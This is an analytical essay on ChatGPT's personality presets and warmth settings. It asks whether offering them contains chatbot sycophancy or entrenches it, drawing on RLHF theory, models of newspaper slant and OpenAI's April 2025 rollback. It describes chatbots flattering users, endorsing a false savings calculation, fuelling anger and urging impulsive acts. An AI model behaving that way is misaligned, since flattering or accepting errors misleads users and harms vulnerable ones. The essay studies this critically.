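# Letting users choose a chatbot's personality: does it contain flattery or entrench it?

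## Warmth, flattery and the default tone of a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Two chatbots can give the same facts, one in an eager tone and the other in a dry one, and people read the difference as personality. In *AIs have ‘personalities’* (2026), Tamilla Triantoro distinguishes the personality that developers design from the one that users perceive. The two often differ. The same user can find a tone cold when developers meant it to be neutral, or flattering when they meant it to be helpful.

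When OpenAI added a list of ready-made personalities to ChatGPT in August 2025, some chatbot makers already let users choose a style of reply. The change came during a dispute about flattery, a few months after OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT fawn on people. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Warmth is the friendliness and empathy in how a reply is worded, and it may or may not come with sycophancy.

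Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "I can't stand my job any more. I have $12,000 saved and I live on $1,500 a month, so if I quit on Friday I have a year to find something better." At that rate, the money would last eight months. Here are four possible replies.

| | Corrects the sum | Accepts the sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "That sounds exhausting, and I can see why you want out. Before Friday, though: $12,000 at $1,500 a month is eight months, so you'd have less time than you're counting on." | "Good for you! You've saved hard and you've clearly thought this through. A whole year is a wonderful thing to give yourself." |
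| **Cold** | "$12,000 at $1,500 a month lasts eight months. You do not have a year." | "A year is sufficient. Give notice in writing on Friday and keep a copy." |

People overlook the cold reply that accepts the sum. It contains no compliment or exclamation mark, but it leaves the user to resign on a false figure, just as the gushing reply does. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that catches it. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (here, the belief in a year), the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy or scrutiny or leaves out a needed correction. Proceeding as if a false premise were true counts as a shift. A friendly tone alone does not, so the warm, sympathetic reply that corrects the sum is not sycophantic.

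Agreement is not a fault in itself either. If the user had saved $18,000, the same answer, "a year is sufficient", would be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. A chatbot that agrees with a wrong answer because it cannot do the division is not flattering the user, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) limits sycophantic agreement to cases where the model gives the right answer to a neutral question and then echoes the user's wrong one.

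Praise and validation are harder to judge. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position or the person. A chatbot could correct the savings sum and still call the user a financial genius. Validation means treating a feeling or choice as understandable, and often nobody can check whether it is deserved. No calculation can show, for example, whether the job is really unbearable. Anthropic has a workable rule of thumb, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The company's classifier checks whether Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, keeps praise in proportion to merit, and speaks frankly whatever the person wants to hear.

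Warmth and flattery can be separated in principle, but it is less clear whether people separate them when they read a chatbot's replies. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, found that readers' sense of a sycophantic chatbot had three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers who saw more sycophancy also tended to see more empathy. Readers judged the chatbot worse for obsequiousness but rather liked the excitement. If users can choose a chatbot's tone, those who ask for more enthusiasm may also get fewer corrections without having asked for that.

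### How a default tone arises

A chatbot's default tone is the one a user gets without changing any setting, and it starts in training. A developer first trains a base model on a large body of text, then adjusts it in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. The company first tunes the base model on example answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them on several reward signals, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the reply, and whether it fits the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses this document to set out how it wants its models to behave, including their personality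 and style. The relative weight of the signals shapes the model's default tone.

Some of the signals come from people's judgments. A rater compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such picks and score new replies in the rater's place. Users give rougher judgments when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could favour agreement, because people like to hear that they are right, and a person who believes a false claim will find no error in a reply that endorses it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how a mild leaning toward agreement can become a strong one. In their idealised account, training multiplies the base model's probability of giving a reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities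 to sum to one, where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training pushes toward high rewards.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the base model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time and otherwise corrects it, and that raters prefer the endorsing reply 60% of the time. Under the standard formula for turning choices into rewards, endorsement then has a reward advantage of log(60/40), so each unit of β multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5. The model endorses the mistake 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5, with the raters' preference unchanged. If raters instead prefer the correction 60–40, endorsement falls to about 5% at β = 5. Training has very little to amplify if the base model almost never endorses the mistake.

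Human raters' preferences probably don't fully explain why chatbots flatter. In three public sets of human ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest preference for validating replies, often strongest where the user deserved agreement. They point to automated judges, which grade replies in place of people, as another possible source. A developer who tells such a judge to reward supportiveness or empathy may get a rubric that marks down disagreement. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models already drift toward an answer that someone asserts in the prompt, while the habit of dropping a correct answer because the user objects mostly appears after post-training.

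After training, a company can still adjust a chatbot through its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. OpenAI's developer guide *Shaping your agent's personality* describes how these instructions steer tone, level of detail and style. Because rewriting the prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training, a company can do it in an evening, as OpenAI did in April 2025 while it prepared to withdraw the update.

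### Three ways to vary the tone

A company can give different users different tones by changing the system prompt, without changing the model. One prompt might ask for encouragement and another for bluntness. This is the cheapest method, and users do something similar when they write their own instructions. Its effect is limited because the instructions act on habits the model has already learned in training. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *AI Sycophancy*, a study of Reddit discussions, report that one user tried several ways of reducing the flattery, found that none worked reliably, and now skips the first paragraph of every answer.

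The developer can also use the personality prompts in training. The model answers some questions with a candid prompt and others with a friendly one, and is rewarded for replies that suit the prompt. It should then follow each prompt more faithfully than a model that was not trained on them. But every reward changes the same weights, so behaviour rewarded under one personality can spread to another or to the default, an effect this report calls transfer.

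Or the company can offer separate models, each with its own weights, and let users pick between them. The newsletter Interconnects stressed the difference between weights and the system prompt in its account of the April 2025 update, which changed both. Separate weights are the best way to keep one group's tone from spreading to another's, but it can still spread if the company uses replies from one model as training examples for the next, which OpenAI's description of its fine-tuning leaves room for. Separate models also cost more, since the company has to train, test and run each one.

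Users mostly cannot tell which method is behind a menu. They see a list of presets, which are ready-made personalities such as Friendly or Candid. In ChatGPT the list appears under the heading "Base style and tone". According to OpenAI's help pages, a preset works together with the user's own instructions and whatever ChatGPT has saved about the user from earlier chats, and a saved preference for serious replies may mute a cheerful preset. Presets also leave some output unchanged, so a user who has selected Friendly and asks for computer code gets plain code. ChatGPT also has controls for single traits such as warmth, which OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* calls characteristics. OpenAI presents these as adjusting style without changing the model's capabilities. That description omits what the savings example suggests users would most want to know, which is whether the warmer setting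 still corrects the sum.

### Divided taste

The commercial case for a menu of personalities is that people want different things. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference."

The disagreement is clear in what users write. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum, covering the second half of 2025. One programmer complained that answers opened by admiring the question. A start-up founder gave ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas, and it approved every one. A user with health anxiety described asking for figures on illnesses, receiving them without any caution, and spiralling.

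Others in the same forum were grateful. A mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, for telling people in distress that seeking help had taken courage. Another user credited ChatGPT's supportive replies with helping them to recognise domestic violence, which their therapist had already suspected. The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussions voiced serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% were positive about it or about related behaviour. They found the posts by searching for words related to flattery and counted each view by matching words against lists, so the figures are weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users hold either view. They do show that liking sycophancy is not limited to a few unusual users.

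Some people enjoy a chatbot's flattery while distrusting it, and others grow wary of it over time. For TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* (June 2026), the journalist Becca Caddy, who dislikes the flattery herself, interviewed people who enjoy it. The woman quoted in the headline rolls her eyes at the praise and doesn't trust it, but still likes it. A man whom the article calls Luca relied on a chatbot's cheerleading while his employer undervalued him, then began to wonder whether it was "love bombing" him and turned its personality settings down. All the interviewees who had relied heavily on a chatbot through a difficult period described a similar change. However, these are people who noticed the flattery and agreed to talk to a journalist about it, so they may not be typical.

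In the Reddit discussions, the users who valued the chatbot's validation were often living with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. But other users in the same forum said that isolated people and those with mental health problems were the most likely to become dependent on it. Letting users choose a chatbot's tone may contain sycophancy, so that it reaches fewer people than before and only those who knowingly chose it. Or it may entrench sycophancy, by giving some users, above all vulnerable ones, a more sycophantic chatbot than they would otherwise have had and keeping them on it.

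## One tone for everyone or a choice of tones: two predictions and a worked example

The argument for containment starts from differences in users' tastes. A company with a single default tone has to compromise between people who like encouragement and people who are annoyed by it. Once those who want warmth have a warm preset, the company can make the default more candid and lose few customers. If most people never open the settings, most will get the candid default, and flattery will be limited to the small segment that asked for it.

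Presets make it easier for the company to reduce flattery in its default tone, but they don't require it to. People who never change the settings may like flattery too, and a company that judges its chatbot by how often they return could leave the default unchanged. Presets also contain flattery only if users who choose the warm one know it may correct them less often.

The argument for entrenchment is that people who most want validation have the most reason to choose the most validating option, the warm preset. Under a single default, the company also had to please users who prefer candour, which limited how much flattery these people got. The warm preset removes that limit. If the company tunes it on the reactions of the people who selected it, their ratings will favour validation more than the ratings of users as a whole, and the preset will probably become more flattering than the old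 default. These users then meet less disagreement, so they have fewer chances to discover that a belief is wrong or that the preset is doing them no good, and they stay on it.

A menu may also reduce complaints from users who dislike flattery, which act as a safeguard. ChatGPT's fawning update of April 2025 changed the default, so it reached people who hated flattery as well as people who liked it, and OpenAI withdrew the update. An equally fawning preset would reach only people who had picked it, and they would probably be slower to complain.

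Both predictions can come true, because the containment prediction is mostly about the average user and the entrenchment prediction is mostly about a minority of users.

### Newspapers that print what readers believe

In economics, product differentiation means selling different versions of a product to people with different tastes. Harold Hotelling's standard model places buyers along a line, such as a beach, and lets sellers choose where to set up their stalls. Buyers consider both the price and how far they have to walk. For chatbots, the line could run from very candid to very validating, and a longer walk would represent more annoyance at a tone that doesn't suit the user. A seller with one stall does best near the middle. With several stalls, it can shorten the walk for almost everyone.

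Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, adapted this model to newspapers. They assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories toward those beliefs by leaving facts out. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, and two newspapers slant the story without printing anything false. One newspaper warns of a recession and omits the earlier figure. The other announces a turnaround, mentions a rise of 0.2 points and omits the rate itself.

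A reader's satisfaction falls with the price of the newspaper, with the square of the slant (even biased readers dislike blatant distortion) and with the square of the distance between the story and the reader's belief. The story that pleases the reader most is a weighted average of the reader's belief b and the true figure d, given by w·b + (1 − w)·d. The weight w grows with the reader's taste for confirmation and shrinks with the reader's dislike of slant.

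Suppose that w is one half, that beliefs about the economy run from −1 (gloomy) to 1 (optimistic), and that the true figure is 0.4. Suppose also that readers value news enough to buy a paper. The model then gives these reports:

| Readers' beliefs | One paper | Two rival papers |
|---|---|---|
| All believe 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.2 | −0.55 and 0.95 |

When all readers share a belief, competition makes newspapers cheaper but no more accurate. When beliefs differ, a single newspaper aims at the middle, while two rivals slant in opposite directions, each toward a belief more extreme than any reader holds (−1.5 and 1.5 in this example). They move apart because similar newspapers have to undercut each other on price, whereas very different ones can each charge their own side more. A newspaper that moves outward loses some readers in the middle, but up to a point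 the higher price more than makes up for the loss.

An owner of both papers would have no rival to undercut. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that such an owner would still publish different papers to suit different tastes, but would not slant them beyond the views of the most extreme readers. A company with several presets is in much the same position. On this model, a menu would give the users who most want validation about as much as they want and no more, though that may be more than the old default gave them.

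The model's result is more hopeful for a "conscientious reader" who buys both papers. The optimistic paper leaves out bad news and the gloomy one leaves out good news, so this reader can recover all the facts by comparing them. Division among readers therefore makes the typical reader's news more slanted but gives the conscientious reader a more accurate picture.

### Where chatbots differ from newspapers

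A newspaper prints the same story for everyone, but a chatbot writes a separate answer for each person. The same sycophantic default can tell an optimist that the economy is recovering and a pessimist that it is collapsing. Differences in belief, which pull a single newspaper toward the middle, therefore don't restrain a chatbot's flattery. A single default is under pressure to compromise only if users differ in how much they want the chatbot to agree with them, and people with opposite politics may want the same amount of agreement.

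Cross-checking also works less well with chatbots than with newspapers. It depends on sources with opposite slants, but two sycophantic chatbots given the same mistaken sum will both lean toward the user's mistake. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, reading two sources that slant the same way is no better than reading only the less slanted one. The user in the savings example would learn that the money lasts eight months only if one of the chatbots was candid enough to correct the sum on its own.

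Price also matters less within one chatbot, because a company that charges the same for every preset gains no pricing power by making its presets extreme. Finally, the newspaper model treats readers' beliefs as fixed and assumes that readers know, on average, how much they will enjoy a paper. It leaves out the possibility that reading a flattering source for months changes what a person believes or wants, and the entrenchment argument depends on that possibility to explain why people stay.

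### Models of competing AI companies

The price motive could still operate between companies. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) models two firms whose AI models produce false positives and false negatives, and whose customers differ in which error they mind more. In one example, firm 1 has a rate of 0.2 for both errors, firm 2 has 0.1 for false positives and 0.3 for false negatives, and each charges 0.1. If firm 1 works on its weakness and cuts false positives to 0.15, the firms become more alike and its price falls to about 0.083. If it instead cuts false negatives, where it already leads, to 0.15, its price rises to about 0.133, so the firm benefits from specialising and customers pay more.

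Kumar's model is about accuracy, and no user in it likes errors. Applied to tone, though, it suggests that a company known for a candid chatbot and a rival known for a warmer one would each gain little by adopting the other's tone.

In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) show when companies converge instead. In their game, platforms choose which AI model to offer, and each user goes to the platform whose output they like best. If one type of user is numerous enough, all the platforms can settle on the model that type prefers. The share of users needed depends on the ratio between the largest difference that the choice of model makes to everyone else and the smallest advantage that the favoured model has with that type. If the two are equal, two-thirds of users is enough. If that advantage is twice as large as that difference, half is enough.

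They also give an example in which a new model makes users worse off on average. Two platforms serve two equally large groups with different models, and users' average score for the best output available to them is 0.85. A third model then appears that both groups like fairly well. Both platforms adopt it, and the average falls to 0.84 because neither platform offers a specialised model any more. If most people prefer a moderately agreeable chatbot, users who want candour might not find much of it by switching companies and would depend on a setting within one product. But the score in this game measures what users like, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot serves them well or flatters them.

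*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest theoretical support for separate tones. It describes a game in which companies have their own aims, like a drug maker that supplies a diagnostic chatbot and would like doctors to prescribe its products. In one version, each company commits to a single way of conversing with everyone, while in the other it can commit to a different way for each user. Users then choose a company, hold a conversation and make a decision.

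The result assumes that each user's interests can be written as a mixture, with no negative weights, of what the various companies want for that user. No single company has to want what the user wants. If this condition holds and companies can personalise, every equilibrium (a situation in which no company gains by changing its own policy) gives each user almost as good a result as a perfectly aligned model that knows only what all the companies know. If each company must use one policy for everybody, there can be equilibria in which the chatbots reveal almost nothing useful, even when the condition holds. A company may withhold information from all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it.

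Collina and colleagues also consider what happens when a new user with unusual preferences joins the market. The earlier users keep their guarantee if companies personalise, but can lose it if companies don't. This resembles the containment argument, with the person who wants flattery as the newcomer. The guarantee relies on complete separation between users, so it would fail if a preset's behaviour transferred to the default.

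The theorem assumes that users try the available models, learn which one leads to the best decisions and choose it. This assumption fails when users have a taste for validation. The user who is about to quit may prefer the chatbot that accepts a year of savings as enough, and may not discover the mistake until the money runs out in the eighth month. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a sister may never find out which answer was better. Personalisation would then give such users more of what they enjoy, but the theorem does not establish whether it would do them any good.

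An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), reaches a conclusion similar to the conscientious reader's. A user with several badly aligned models can do as well as with one aligned model if their misalignments differ enough. Chatbots that all lean toward agreeing with the user probably don't meet that condition, so consulting more of them would give the user more agreement.

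*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models the part of entrenchment that happens inside a conversation, with one user and one sycophantic chatbot. The user revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, and can still spiral into a false belief. The entrenchment argument needs a user who both chooses a chatbot and is changed by it, but the market models keep users' tastes fixed and this model leaves out choice.

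### How much agreement people want

A choice of tones can entrench flattery only if some people want more agreement than the default gives them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated their likelihood of using a chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher after a sycophantic exchange, both in a hypothetical conversation and in a live one. These were stated intentions, and nobody tracked whether participants came back.

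The researchers found no participant trait that significantly changed the effects, which complicates both arguments. If nearly everyone likes agreement to a similar degree, vulnerable users may choose much the same tones as everyone else. But the market would then be more like the newspaper market in which all readers share a belief, and the company would have less reason to make its default candid.

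*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people like agreement only up to a point. The study gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, including investment choices, gifts of money and forecasts. After saying which way they leaned, some participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and the instructions widened this gap to 59 points. Participants rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker.

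The two results are compatible if people like a moderate amount of agreement but tire of more. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their own result this way, and suggest that existing chatbots may already be near the level users like best. They also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time. A very sycophantic preset might therefore attract few users.

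But these are averages over people whom the researchers assigned to a chatbot, and the entrenchment argument is about people who would choose the sycophantic version. If one participant in twenty loved it and the others disliked it, the average would still fall. The decisions in the experiment were also about money and policy, and people have less reason to seek comfort there than in a conversation about a divorce.

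### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Let a chatbot's level of sycophancy be the share of replies that ought to contain a correction and don't. At a level of 0.5, the chatbot lets half of all mistakes like the savings sum go by. The average level across users, E, is then

E = (1 − u)·d + u·(sum over options of share × level)

Here d is the level of the default, uptake u is the fraction of users who have switched to another option, and each "share" is the fraction of those switchers using a given option.

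Before the company adds a menu, everyone uses a default with a level of 0.5, so E is 0.5. The company then lowers the default to 0.2 and adds a validating option at 0.9 and a candid one at 0.1. One user in ten chooses an option, and 55% of them pick the validating one.

| Users | Share of all users | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Choose the validating option | 5.5% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
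| Choose the candid option | 4.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average (E) | | 0.5 | 0.234 |

Average sycophancy falls by more than half, as the containment argument implies. But 5.5% of users go from a chatbot that misses half of their mistakes to one that misses nine in ten, as the entrenchment argument implies. Of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, that would be 27.5 million people.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from lowering the default. If the company adds both options but leaves the default at 0.5, E is 0.504, slightly worse than before. If it lowers the default to 0.2 and adds no options, E is 0.2, slightly better than with the menu. The menu is therefore responsible for the improvement only if the company would not have lowered the default without it. If the company would have done so anyway, adding the menu gives some people more flattery, and the company gains only their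 business.

Suppose that half of a group of vulnerable users, such as isolated people who turn to a chatbot for reassurance, choose an option, and that 90% of those choosers take the validating one. The group's average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is 0.51. The group gains nothing on average, but half of its members now have the more candid default and 45% are on the validating option. If the group makes up 5% of all users and the figures in the table still hold for the whole population, it accounts for about two-fifths of everyone on the validating option.

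Transfer makes the chatbot more sycophantic for everyone who stays on the default. Suppose that training the validating preset raises the default's sycophancy from 0.2 to 0.3, much as habits from ChatGPT's Nerdy preset reached people who had not chosen it. E then rises by 0.09, to 0.324, because the change affects 90% of users. The vulnerable group's average rises to 0.56, worse than before the menu existed. By comparison, making the validating option more sycophantic, from 0.9 to 1.0, adds only 0.0055 to E.

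The averages count every missed correction as equally harmful. Harm may grow faster than the level does, since a user whose chatbot corrects half of their mistakes still has a good chance of hearing an objection to a bad plan, while a user whose chatbot corrects one in ten has little chance of hearing one. If harm is the square of the level, the average for all users falls from 0.25 to about 0.08, while the vulnerable group's rises from 0.25 to 0.385. If that group is 5% of users, its loss would outweigh everyone else's gain only if a unit of harm to a vulnerable person counted about 26 times as much as a unit of harm to anyone else. That weight is hard to justify if the harm is a wrong sum, but much easier if it is a psychotic episode or a suicide.

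### Six quantities to look for

Real products and experiments can replace the invented numbers, at least in part:

- The level of the default before and after a company adds choices. This matters most for the average, and a fair comparison also needs some idea of what the company would have done without the menu.
- Uptake, counted in replies as well as in users. If the 10% who choose an option send three times as many messages as other people, their options produce 25% of all replies.
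- Who chooses which option. An overall split of 55 to 45 is compatible with a split of 90 to 10 among the people most likely to come to harm.
- How sycophantic each option is, measured by whether it still corrects mistakes. A warm preset that corrects as often as the default has a level of 0.2 in the example, however many compliments it pays.
- How much transfer there is from the options to the default.
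- The harm that a given level does to a given user over months of use, including whether it makes the user less likely to switch back.

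## ChatGPT's personality presets and warmth settings

OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities in the same week that it withdrew a flattering update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

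In its second post on the episode, dated 2 May, OpenAI said the problem went beyond flattery. The updated model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions.

In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes in the update, which were meant to make better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory and to include fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

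Before the launch, a few expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings and usage showed that they liked it. Nothing in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

In the first post, from earlier in the week, OpenAI gave a shorter diagnosis, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also proposed a second remedy, writing that people who disagree with the default should be able to adjust it, "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", and that users would be able to "choose from multiple default personalities". The 2 May post lists six changes to how OpenAI reviews its updates, including a promise to block launches over personality problems, but a choice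 of personalities isn't among them.

I think the omission makes sense, because the two remedies solve different problems. Checking the default for sycophancy protects people who never open the settings. Offering a choice of tones helps people who prefer a different one, but it relies on the kind of evidence that misled OpenAI in April. Someone who keeps a warm preset after enjoying it for an afternoon has judged it on short-term feedback, as the users in the A/B test did.

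### Four presets, then seven, then six

OpenAI released the first presets with GPT‑5 on 7 August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented them as a "research preview" for all users, who could switch them on and off at any time and change ChatGPT's tone without writing their own instructions. Of the four presets, Tom's Guide described Cynic as dry and sarcastic, Robot as emotionless and direct, and Nerd as curious and excitable. Listener, the warm one, was calm and empathetic and gently reflected the user's thoughts back.

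OpenAI's only claim about the presets and flattery was that all four "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy." It didn't give a score for any preset, explain what the bar was, or say whether a preset could meet it and still be more sycophantic than the default. If the bar were flattery in no more than 6% of test replies, for example, a Robot that flattered in 1% and a Listener that flattered in 5.9% would both pass.

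According to the same post, GPT‑5 cut the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts that OpenAI designed to draw out sycophancy. That figure is for GPT‑5 as a whole, so it doesn't measure the effect of the presets. It also doesn't show how often ChatGPT flatters people in ordinary use, because the prompts were deliberately provocative.

Still, the figure is the best public evidence that the default became less sycophantic around the time the menu appeared, as the containment argument predicts. It is weak evidence that the menu caused the change. OpenAI credited new tests and training examples that taught the model not to over-agree. It began that work in response to the April rollback and would probably have done it without any presets.

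On 12 November 2025 OpenAI released GPT‑5.1 and lengthened the list of presets. SD Times reported which options OpenAI had kept, updated and added, and quoted the company's explanation that the new set reflected "how people naturally steer the model". The table includes the list on OpenAI's current help page.

| August 2025 | November 2025 | Current list |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default (updated) | Default |
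| Listener | Friendly (updated) | Friendly |
| Robot | Efficient (updated) | Efficient |
| Cynic | Cynical | Cynical |
| Nerd | Nerdy | Withdrawn |
| | Professional | Professional |
| | Candid | Candid |
| | Quirky | Quirky |

In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, explained why the company offers these options. She wrote that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT, and that some wanted very direct, neutral replies while others wanted empathy and conversation. Many also preferred a few guided options to a long page of settings. But Simo acknowledged that customization could go too far. If she could edit her husband's traits, she wrote, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, and she could see why that would be a bad idea. She said that where to draw the line was one of the central questions in the company's debates about customization,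 but did not say where OpenAI had drawn it.

The default also became warmer, the opposite of what the containment argument predicts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced this change to the model most people used, although anyone who wanted warmth could choose Friendly. The company said users had asked for an AI that was enjoyable to talk to, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1 Model With New Personalization Options* reported that many had preferred the older GPT‑4o to its replacement. The announcement does not mention sycophancy tests for the default or the presets.

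One of OpenAI's own before-and-after examples suggests that a warmer default may also be more sycophantic, though it need not be. A user who has spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT‑5 answers that most people "probably didn't think that", explains that we overestimate how much others notice, and suggests keeping a stain remover and a spare top at work. GPT‑5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons for longer before it answers, opens with "no, they didn't" and adds that most people would have crumbled a bit and that the user's colleagues probably respected them for powering through. Neither model had information about what the colleagues thought, but only GPT‑5 hedged its answer to the question. GPT‑5 also offered some praise, so the difference is one of degree, and this is a single example that OpenAI chose to show the new tone.

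Some users did not want ChatGPT to display feelings. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) called such displays phony but praised the personality setting as the best feature OpenAI had added to ChatGPT that year. Without that setting, users with this view might have complained loudly about the default.

After GPT‑5.2 appeared in December 2025, some users complained instead that ChatGPT's tone was too cold. On 19 December OpenAI gave everyone controls to change it, having begun a small trial of similar controls in November. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported four new settings, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* said sliders would have been better.

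Four characteristics with three positions each give 81 combinations, or 648 with the eight base styles available at the time. OpenAI's August claim about sycophancy covered four presets without these adjustments. OpenAI has published no result for Friendly with More warmth and More enthusiasm, an obvious combination to check even if nobody would expect the company to test all 648.

OpenAI has since withdrawn Nerdy, after its habits turned up in replies to people who had not chosen it, leaving six presets and the default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no change to presets or characteristics between mid-August and 30 October 2026, but they do record that since October, ordinary chats have run on GPT‑6 Sol for most paying users and GPT‑6 Luna for Free and Go users. A new model may follow a preset's instructions differently, so the August 2025 result for GPT‑5 is weak evidence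 of how the presets behave now.

### Which setting prevails

A user can now influence ChatGPT's tone in at least five ways: picking a preset, adjusting the characteristics, writing custom instructions, letting ChatGPT save memories, and asking for a tone in the chat. Custom instructions are free text that ChatGPT takes into account in every conversation, and memories are details it keeps from earlier conversations. OpenAI has only partly explained what happens when these conflict.

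| Conflict | OpenAI's published answer |
|---|---|
| Preset and saved memory | The memory may override the preset or mute it |
| Preset and a request in the chat | The request can adjust or obscure the preset |
| Preset and a piece of work, such as code or an email draft | The user's instructions and the context decide the style |
| Preset and custom instructions | They work together; no order of priority |
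| Preset and characteristics | They work together; no order of priority |
| Any of these and the safety rules | The safety rules stay the same |

Specific guidance generally overrides the preset. This helps someone who has Quirky switched on and needs a sober letter to a landlord, but it also means that a preset's name doesn't guarantee its behaviour. If a user asks ChatGPT, in a bad week, to remember that she finds criticism hard to take, and months later selects Candid because she wants a blunt opinion of a business plan, the old memory may soften the new preset, and she may have forgotten that it exists. OpenAI said in a May 2025 post that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

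With GPT‑5.1, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT may also offer to update a user's settings when they ask for a particular tone during a chat. The user can undo the change at any time. This is convenient for most people, but someone in distress who asks for a gentler reply may be invited to make a one-time request a lasting preference. The entrenchment argument expects people to settle on a validating tone in this way.

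Since GPT‑5.1, a change of style also takes effect in every chat, including old ones, whereas before it applied only to chats the user started afterwards. (For custom instructions, OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) still mentions only new conversations.) This conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's user research, which Simo reported as showing that most people want a single assistant that can tell which topics call for empathy and which for directness. A person who chooses Friendly for conversations about a divorce will also have Friendly on when asking how long $12,000 will last.

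The user could easily get a second opinion from ChatGPT by pasting the savings plan into a temporary chat and comparing the answers. A temporary chat is left out of the user's history, and by default it doesn't use memories or custom instructions. It is unclear from the release notes describing this whether the preset still applies there.

### Style and substance

OpenAI maintains that all these settings affect only style. It writes on its help page that ChatGPT keeps the same abilities and safety rules whichever personality the user picks. Simo made the same point about the longer list in November 2025, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported the same assurance about characteristics in December.

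The "same capabilities" claim is plausible as far as abilities go. *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1’s eight new personalities* explains that a preset changes the instructions that accompany each prompt and leaves the underlying model unchanged, so a model that can divide 12,000 by 1,500 under Efficient can also do it under Friendly. But sycophancy depends mostly on how a chatbot uses its abilities. A model that can do the division may still congratulate the user on a year of freedom. A preset with the same capabilities could therefore correct people less often, and only experiments can show whether warmer settings do.

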